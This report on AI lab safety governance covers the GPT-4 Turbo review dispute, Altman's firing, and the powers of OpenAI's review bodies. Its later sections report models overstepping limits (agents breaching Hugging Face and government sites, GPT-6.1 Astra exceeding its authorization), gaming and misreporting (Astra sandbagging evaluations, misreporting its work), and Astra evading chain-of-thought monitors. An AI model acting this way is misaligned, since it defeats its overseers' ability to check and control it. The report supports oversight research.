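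If the magazine's account is right, at least one of OpenAI's directors knew about the missed review roughly two months before Microsoft opened the new Bing to users. The directors had no authority over Microsoft's products, but they could have told Altman to object through the joint safety board or to demand an explanation from Microsoft before the launch. Neither account describes them doing so.

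### GPT-4 Turbo

The later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is better documented. Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need a safety review. Murati asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and he replied on Slack, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression."

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the episode in a 52-page memo he sent to three fellow directors that autumn. He headed the passage "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB." The abbreviation indicates that Altman was talking about the joint safety board.

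Murati later gave her account under oath, in a video deposition played in court on 6 May 2026 during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. A lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "No". Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she testified she had confirmed with Kwon that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She said she then made sure the model went through the joint safety board, to be safe.

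Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, gave the jury a different account the next day. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, Piedmont Exedra reported.

| | Murati | Musk's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| What Altman claimed | The legal department had exempted the model from review | The model needed no review |
| What happened next | Murati checked with Kwon and sent the model for review | Altman released the model without a review |
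| Basis for the claim | Sworn testimony from a participant | A premise in questions to an expert witness |

Altman makes a false statement in both versions, but they differ on whether the model escaped review as a result. Murati's version deserves more weight because she had first-hand knowledge. Most of her testimony also hurt Altman, so she had little reason to invent a review that made the episode look less serious, though she did have some reason to present herself as a careful executive. Molo's version is not evidence, because it was a premise that he, as a lawyer, put to David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance.

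The two versions might conflict less than they seem to, because "went through" could mean only that the joint safety board received the model, not that its members approved it before the launch. Peters doesn't report the review's date, outcome or any conditions.

In his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the joint safety board. He also said that every screenshot in that part of his memo came from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about the matter. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position on the review, but he later realised that his knowledge was second-hand. He told OpenAI's lawyer that the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". His memo therefore adds little to Murati's account, and the main independent support for her account is Kwon's message.

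The Verge describes each of the exhibits that the court released on 29 and 30 April, and none deals with GPT-4 Turbo. They mostly concern OpenAI's founding, Musk's donations and his quarrels with the other founders. The file that OpenAI's staff prepared for the review, or any record of the joint safety board's decision, would be much better evidence.

Kwon wrote that he was confused about where Altman had got his impression, which could describe a misunderstanding and does not prove that Altman lied. Murati testified that the statement was untrue, but that does not show that Altman knew it was. An OpenAI representative told the magazine's reporters that the matter was "not a big deal".

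Murati says the model did not reach the public unreviewed, so OpenAI's answer is reasonable on that point. It is weaker as a defence of the process. The model went to the joint safety board because Murati happened to check with a colleague. If she had taken Altman's word, his mistaken report of a legal opinion could have been enough to avoid the review.

### The firing

Sutskever had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before he acted on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He said in his deposition that he had been waiting until most of the directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman, which eventually happened after a series of departures for unrelated reasons.

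Sutskever's memo grew out of his talks with Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. One of the three, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would "find a way" to make the discussions go away. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman.

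The directors voted to remove Altman on 16 November 2023 and made Murati interim chief executive. Sutskever texted Altman to ask him to talk at noon the next day, a Friday, and Altman learned of the decision on a video call, according to a post by co-founder Greg Brockman reported by Fortune (2023). On legal advice, the directors announced only that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples, although the memo contained many.

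The directors soon lost support inside OpenAI because of the lack of examples. Hagey describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless they explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. Murati had supplied many of the screenshots, yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She feared that the company would fall apart. In a deposition that 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) paraphrases in Chinese, Toner described Murati as watching to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind.

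More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave and follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their board seats, and only D'Angelo stayed.

It is unclear whether the directors would have kept more support if they had described the safety approvals. Employees might have seen the missing GPT-4 approvals as a reason for a director to worry. They might equally have learned that nobody was hurt and signed the letter anyway. Many also had money at stake, because an investor had suspended a planned deal that would have let them sell shares and suggested it would go ahead only if Altman returned.

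### How much the approvals mattered

In her first long public account, in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright to the directors. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she rejected speculation that a technological advance had frightened them. She said, for example, that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and she said Altman then lied to other directors to try to remove her.

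That dispute is a reason for some caution about Toner's account, since Altman was trying to push her out around the time she was deciding whether to dismiss him. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. Sutskever, who wanted Altman removed, testified that he too had once supported asking Toner to leave because of the paper.

Toner and McCauley gave similar reasons at the trial. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to their oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley described "buckets of concerns" that included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. She testified that the nonprofit's structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed,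 and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

Murati explained her own complaints more narrowly. She testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and gave the GPT-4 Turbo dispute as one example of how he made her job harder. This does not contradict Toner. Hearing two different accounts of a legal opinion is a management problem for a chief technology officer, but a director who learned of the exchange would also have to wonder what else the chief executive had misreported, including things the directors could learn only from him.

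The evidence suggests that the safety approvals contributed to the firing mainly as examples of dishonesty. The Verge (2026) lists safety among the subjects of the alleged lies and omissions. But Sutskever's memo also covered disputes over who ran research, conflicting promises to executives and Altman's departure from an earlier job. The directors were also unhappy that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. No director has claimed that the firing was an attempt to stop a dangerous model. After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and in March 2024 the company announced that the firm had attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety.

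OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, because it reassured customers. It also oversimplifies a little, since the trust had broken down partly over what Altman said about safety reviews. A director who cannot rely on the chief executive's account of a review has a safety problem even if every model released so far has been harmless. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, similarly told the jury that a board should not tolerate false statements about whether a model needs review, even if the model turns out to be safe, because safety is central to OpenAI's mission.

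It is unclear whether the directors would have fired Altman without these episodes, since they had other complaints and Sutskever had long wanted a change. But the episodes were unusually strong evidence because the directors could check Altman's words against a document or a named colleague's answer. Complaints that he told different people different things depended more on whose memory the directors believed.

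### Altman's testimony and the verdict

Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility. He disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Reports of his testimony contain no detailed reply about GPT-4's features or what he told Murati about OpenAI's lawyers. When The Verge asked him why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be a better question for them.

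Nearly everyone who testified about Altman had something at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. Murati runs another competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats after trying to dismiss him. Sutskever's testimony is the hardest to discount because he had reasons to favor OpenAI. He still held a financial interest in the company that had grown since he left, and he believed it was probably paying his legal fees. He still confirmed that he had written the memo and that it reflected his view at the time.

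The jury did not have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late. Its nine members deliberated for less than two hours, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The deadline has no bearing on whether Altman misled anyone about a safety review, so the verdict did not settle whether he knew that GPT-4's features lacked approval, deliberately kept the India test from the directors, or invented the legal exemption for GPT-4 Turbo, or whether the directors were right to fire him. A jury that reached the substance of the case might have left these questions open too, because Musk was suing over OpenAI's charitable mission and the money investors and executives stood to make from it. Nobody had asked the court to rule on whether OpenAI or Microsoft was legally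 bound to wait for the joint safety board's approval.

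## Who inside OpenAI can stop a release now?

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to release a model. The directors can reverse that decision, while the staff group that examines the safety evidence can only make recommendations. OpenAI set out this arrangement in the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and still appears to follow it, although it said in August 2026 that it would revise the document. The board had no safety committee when Toner and McCauley were directors. It now has one with a stated power to delay a launch, but no public record shows the board using that power.

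### What reaches the Safety Advisory Group

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. For each, it describes what a model at the "High" and "Critical" levels could do. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a broad goal.

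Staff start with automated tests and choose in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They try to measure the model at its most capable, with its refusals mostly removed and the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and before deciding it can ask for deeper work, such as a laboratory study or tests by outside specialists.

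If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. For a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, staff might claim that it refuses such requests even when users try to trick it, and cite red-team results. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

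The framework requires review of every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to outsiders, powerful new agents that only its own staff will use, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it. Fine-tuning was one of the GPT-4 features whose approval Toner questioned in 2022. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the SAG decides. Under that rule, a dispute like the one over GPT-4 Turbo would go to the SAG, and a reported opinion from the legal department would not settle it.

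### Management decides

The SAG sends all its recommendations to the chief executive or the chief executive's designate, whom OpenAI calls its Leadership. Leadership can accept whatever risk remains. It can also decide without the SAG's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster", or block a decision by refusing to finish its work. Leadership therefore does not need the SAG's approval, though it has to expect the SAG's advice on every covered release.

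Leadership also appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Someone who opposes a launch may therefore need the chief executive's support to be reappointed.

The rule against filibusters isn't limited to emergencies, so OpenAI's leadership can go ahead with an ordinary launch while the SAG is still asking questions. There is a case for letting management act alone, because a committee that could stall forever might hold up an urgent change that made a model safer. But OpenAI has a separate fast track for emergencies, in which the SAG handles a report urgently and its chair coordinates with leadership.

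Overruling the SAG leaves a record, because OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, unless the information is highly sensitive, and can report suspected violations of the framework. A chief executive who rejected a warning would have to expect colleagues to find out, which would make rejecting it riskier, especially since OpenAI staff have published open letters before.

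The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. A release that the SAG would have opposed could still become acceptable after a competitor releases a model with weaker safeguards.

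### What the directors can reverse

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives "the Board", meaning all the directors, the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. The wording differs slightly in OpenAI's September 2024 announcement, where the SSC, "along with the full board", oversees launches and can delay them. This could mean that the committee can delay a launch by itself or that it needs the other directors to agree. The difference would matter if the committee wanted a delay and most of the other directors sided with the chief executive.

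OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring made the wording even less clear, because the framework predates it by six months and does not distinguish the Foundation's directors from the company's. "The Board" presumably means the Foundation's board, since the SSC is a committee of that board.

The directors also have to act in time, because the framework doesn't require leadership to wait for them. If they hear of a decision the night before a launch, they have one night to reverse it. After launch, they could still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but that would not undo an attack somebody had already carried out with it.

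Above all, the directors need information that does not come only from the chief executive. Under the first version of the framework, the SAG reported to them directly. Under the 2025 version it no longer does, and OpenAI promises the SSC "visibility into processes". According to the 2024 announcement, the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, but the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. The directors could discover a misleading briefing through that contact if they use it to check what they are told, as Toner did when she asked for the paperwork on GPT-4.

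### From Altman's committee to Kolter's

The directors created the SSC on 28 May 2024, six months after Altman's return. As OpenAI (2024) described it, the committee would review the company's safety processes over 90 days and make recommendations to the full board, but had no power to stop anything. Bret Taylor, who chaired the board, led it with Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman, who as chief executive was responsible for the safeguards under review. Five senior OpenAI employees were also members, including the heads of preparedness, alignment and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

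After the 90 days, the directors changed the committee's membership and powers. On 16 September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, and the announcement listed no employees. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that Altman had left the committee. At the same time, the committee gained its stated authority over launches.

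OpenAI also disclosed the committee's first review of a model, o1. The SSC examined the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether the model was fit to launch and the results of its safety evaluations. OpenAI did not say whether the review took place before the launch or whether the committee's comments changed anything.

### The agreements with the attorneys general

The SSC gained outside backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, negotiated the agreements OpenAI needed for its new corporate structure. They made Kolter's oversight a key part of those agreements, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, which carries an Associated Press interview with him. OpenAI promised to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations. Bonta's memorandum gives Kolter "full observation rights" at the company's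 board meetings and access to the information the board receives about safety decisions. Kolter is the only person the memorandum names besides Bonta.

The interview describes the committee as able to halt a release that it finds unsafe. Kolter put it more mildly, saying that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and a company can turn down a request. He may only have been being polite, since OpenAI's 2024 announcement uses the word "authority", but his wording matters because he would have to exercise that authority.

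Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Their main effect may therefore be to make those powers harder to remove. Before October 2025, the directors who created the committee could presumably have reduced its role on their own. If they did so now, OpenAI would risk a dispute with two state attorneys general.

Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Disclosure could alert competitors to trouble with OpenAI's next model or help someone exploit the problem. These reasons for confidentiality are weaker for old cases. The committee could report each year how many launches it had delayed, without naming them, which would at least show whether it had ever used its main power.

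Kolter described the committee's work more broadly than the framework does. He told the interviewer that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", not only existential ones. The SSC might therefore review a chatbot that harms users' mental health, which the SAG would have no reason to examine under the framework.

### Has OpenAI rewritten the framework?

On 18 August 2026, a month after its agents' breach of Hugging Face came to light, OpenAI said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since, and in September it still used the April 2025 thresholds to assess a new model, GPT-6 Astra.

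The revision was already late by OpenAI's own plan. In April 2025 the company had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Its rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and confirmed this on 1 September, without having published an update.

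OpenAI halted only part of its work, so whether it followed the instruction to halt depends on how strictly one reads that instruction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models the company intended to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, and many other Astra workloads stopped until they met tougher security rules. OpenAI kept running smaller-scale training and evaluations.

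OpenAI could reply that the instruction did not apply until it was sure about Astra on 1 September, by which time it had described the necessary safeguards. This reply is weaker because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with AI laws in California and the European Union, says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. On that basis, the instruction would have applied from 7 August. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the smaller runs already had the stronger safeguards and helped it test them.

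The *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves deployment decisions to the same appendix of the Preparedness Framework and creates no second authority over launches. OpenAI must present important changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* to the SSC "for oversight", a weaker requirement than approval. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risks. The document sets a lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, since it covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

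The clearest new powers to stop work apply to training. OpenAI's software now monitors training runs and tests in which its most capable models use tools, and the company wants an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. If a model seems to have broken a critical security boundary, the software pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An on-call engineer may therefore be able to stop a dangerous run long before the SAG or the directors could meet. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model such as Astra must pass before employees can use it.

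These rules do not help a reviewer who objects to a launch. In its latest description of launch decisions, a post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. In April 2025, it had made the SAG responsible for reviewing every deployment that the framework covers. The new wording may only reflect the number of routine decisions now made as models move between stages. But if it carries over into the rewritten framework, someone in management will choose which releases the SAG reviews.

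### GPT-4o in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o before it launched the model in May 2024. The first version of its Preparedness Framework was then in force. According to AGORA, that version gave the technical work to a Preparedness team that reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The Safety and Security Committee did not yet exist.

OpenAI's responses to suggestions that it was careless did not address the shortage of time. It said that more than 70 outside experts had helped red team GPT-4o, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). It had also promised not to release a model that scored above "Medium" risk under the first framework until safeguards brought the score back down. But even 70 experts can have too little time, and hurried testers are more likely to underestimate a model's risk.

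GPT-4o was probably below the danger level anyway. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That statement is based on OpenAI's own evaluations, but it covers later and stronger models than GPT-4o. The lasting concern is who could have insisted on another week of testing, since leadership could have declined one even if the SAG had recommended it.

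In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, despite some testers' doubts, and then withdrew it. The chain of review described above was probably never involved. OpenAI reviews an update under the framework only if it could plausibly reach a dangerous capability threshold, and a change of tone would not. The version of the framework published that month removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks and left it to other policies. The people responsible for the product were therefore free to overrule the testers.

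A chatbot's flattery can cause harm, for instance when it agrees with a user's decision to stop taking medication. Kolter's later description of the SSC's work would cover that kind of harm, but there is no public sign that the committee considered the update before or after its release. The withdrawal shows that OpenAI can reverse a bad release quickly when management agrees it was a mistake.

### The clearance of GPT-6 Astra

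GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI classified at Critical, the framework's highest level, which had until then "remained theoretical", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. OpenAI reported its findings in two stages, first when it classified the model on 1 September 2026 and again when it released it on 3 September.

There was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it also escaped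 the protections of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

OpenAI then concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave each model a nearly impossible task and the chance to cheat by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first.

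That is the standard the SAG is supposed to apply, so the group probably assessed Astra. But neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, names the SAG, the SSC or any person who approved the launch. Amelia Glaese, a vice president who oversees safety work, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision to reporters. Under the standing procedure, management decides after a recommendation from the SAG and a briefing for the SSC, so that is most likely what happened. OpenAI has not confirmed this or disclosed whether the directors saw the evidence before the launch.

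A strict reviewer could have used one finding to argue for a delay. OpenAI relies partly on monitoring software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, to catch bad behaviour. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

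OpenAI replied that these results came largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came from software that reads the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less would receive fewer flags without behaving any better. The simulated Hugging Face test is stronger evidence because it recorded what the models tried to do.

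Under the framework, if a model at the High or Critical level shows that it can undermine its safeguards, the argument for releasing it has to hold up despite that ability. The SAG therefore should have asked whether Astra's other protections would be enough if the monitors failed. OpenAI could point to the refusals, the limits on access and the model's better behaviour overall, and a reasonable reviewer might have accepted this. OpenAI has not disclosed what the SAG thought or whether anyone asked for more time.

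### Who held back GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it was holding back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Jain that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". It also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Jain said OpenAI wanted a model that kept working when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model may also be more willing to go beyond what the user allowed.

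These findings are about the model's behaviour, but the framework's thresholds are based on capability, so a model well below the Critical level can still delete files without permission. The November post shows that OpenAI now requires evidence of good behaviour at each stage of training and deployment, which is probably the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and CBS News attributes the decision to delay the model to the company. Neither mentions the SAG or the SSC. OpenAI's November post lists the model among those it holds back when "we need more time", and doesn't name a committee either. Management probably made the decision on the advice of its safety staff. The SSC may have privately asked for the delay, but OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, because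 it would have shown that its directors' oversight works.

The case shows that OpenAI's managers will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, but not what happens when they don't want to. The circumstances also made caution easier. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day, and OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week after its agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. Releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its authority would have looked reckless that week, whatever the committees thought.

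### New members and outside assessors

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human intentions from 2017 to 2021, founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The Foundation said that in his government post he would recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

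Christiano could make the committee harder to mislead, because a director who has done safety research can notice a missing test in a Safeguards Report, where another might have to rely on the summary. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The same article describes the SSC as having "final authority" over releases, which is more than OpenAI's framework gives it.

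In October, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three researchers whom OpenAI had let go, published a letter to its directors and safety committees. According to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν*, a Greek report that draws on CNBC, they asked OpenAI to suspend development of models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI had reported this weakness in Astra a month earlier. It denied that the researchers' departure had anything to do with their safety concerns, and said it agreed with the letter's basic principle. The SSC does not appear to have responded publicly.

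On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements allowing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI systems, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to investigate, among other things, whether OpenAI's monitors would catch a model that was working against its developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

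The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. None of the terms quoted there gives the assessors a vote on a release. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors could not be trusted, it could tell the company and, within the limits of those terms, the public, but the decision to stop the launch would still rest with management or the directors.

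## Why are internal vetoes bypassed, and what would make one hold?

The companies have said much more about which models go to their review bodies than about what happens when someone overrules or ignores those bodies. The table below covers the same five questions for each body. "Documented" means the company has described or confirmed the point, "reported" means it comes from journalists or other outsiders, and "unknown" means no public account settles it.

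| Body | What triggers a review | Who appoints the members | What evidence they see | Who can overrule them | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's IRC | Regular meetings on projects, papers and collaborations (documented) | Staff rotated (documented); who chose them (unknown) | Outside experts' advice on AlphaFold (documented); otherwise unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
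| Google DeepMind's RSC | Model development and planned releases (documented) | Two executives chair it (documented); who chooses members (unknown) | Tests by a group outside the development team (documented) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Model launches (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Unknown | Shane Legg leads it (documented); who chooses members (unknown) | Unknown | It makes recommendations (documented); who can reject them (unknown) | Unknown |
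| Joint safety board (DSB) | Agreed capability thresholds (documented); their level (unknown) | Unknown | Files from both companies' staff (documented) | Unknown | Later approval of the India test (documented); any penalty (unknown) |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Council | Difficult questions from product groups (documented) | Microsoft's president and technology chief chaired it in 2023 (documented); who chooses members (unknown) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
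| OpenAI's SAG | Frontier releases, powerful internal agents, major changes (documented) | The chief executive or a designate (documented) | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards (documented) | The chief executive or a designate (documented) | Staff can report violations (documented); any penalty (unknown) |
| OpenAI's SSC | Launches (documented); which ones (unknown) | Foundation directors sit on it (documented) | Management's briefings and contact with safety staff (documented) | "Final authority" over releases (reported); the full board's role (unknown) | Unknown |

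OpenAI has disclosed more about the SAG than is public about the other review bodies, and according to those disclosures the chief executive appoints the group and can overrule it. Openness about a committee is therefore poor evidence of its strength. Four things about the Launch Review forum are unknown, so it could be the strongest of these bodies or the weakest.

### How a review fails

A team can skip a review in good faith if the rule does not make clear what needs one. Microsoft has confirmed that it tested an early GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had reviewed it, but has not confirmed why. Staff may not have thought a small test counted as a release, but that is an inference. A rule can also leave unclear whether a model used only internally needs review. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a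 finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking the earlier access it recommends, but its point about timing holds whoever does the testing.

Reviewers and directors can also get bad information from the people they oversee. In her sworn account of the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, Mira Murati said that OpenAI's chief executive misreported a legal opinion about whether a review was necessary. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes subtler problems. A company may withhold or overemphasise information, deliver it late, or bury the important part in a long document. The paper suggests that board members build good relationships with a few trusted employees and check one source against another, much as Murati did over GPT-4 Turbo.

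In India the approval came after the test, as Microsoft has also confirmed. Reviewers who assess a test after it has run have to decide both whether it was safe and whether the team broke the rule by running it without approval. Approving the test settles only the first question. The joint safety board could have found the risk tolerable and still recorded a breach, but it is not known whether it did.

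The companies mentioned no penalty, which suggests there was none, though managers may have disciplined people privately. If no one was penalized, a product team had little to lose by skipping the review and something to gain by launching early. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier give an example of this commercial pressure. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google reportedly said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

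A partner that already has the model may be able to use it without the other company's agreement. Microsoft gave Bing users access to the early GPT-4, and OpenAI may have had no practical way to prevent this, though that is an inference because the full licence terms are not public. The problem could now spread, because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can offer the same technology to other companies. A contract could deal with it by letting a partner run a new model only after the joint review has approved it.

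These weaknesses compound one another. Even a clear trigger would not have protected users in India if Microsoft could run the model without OpenAI's help and expected no consequences.

### A committee that managers cannot overrule

American hospitals and universities work under a stronger rule. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews research on human subjects, such as drug trials, before it begins. Under *Review by Institution* in the Code of Federal Regulations, an institution's officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. *Review by institution* in the online edition (eCFR) has an almost identical rule for research under the food and drug laws.

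Under the American rule, a hospital director can stop a study that the IRB has approved but cannot start one over the IRB's objection, so the IRB has a full veto. A study also cannot start while the IRB is still deciding, which means delay blocks it just as refusal does. OpenAI's rule against filibusters by the SAG has the opposite effect, because OpenAI wanted to avoid the risk of delay that the American rule accepts.

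An IRB's power lasts because the hospital did not create the one-way rule and cannot repeal it, and because an institution generally has to certify IRB approval before it takes part in research funded by the US health department. OpenAI could add the same rule to its Preparedness Framework, but it could also remove it later. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general give the SSC some outside protection, but they protect the committee's existence and stated role better than any particular refusal.

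The comparison has limits. An institution chooses its own IRB, so the committee is not wholly independent, and the rule does not stop an IRB from approving a bad study. A clinical trial also has a known number of participants who can be followed, whereas a chatbot may reach millions of people within days. If anything, this makes review before release more important, but also harder, because reviewers have to judge uses that nobody has described to them.

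### What researchers recommend

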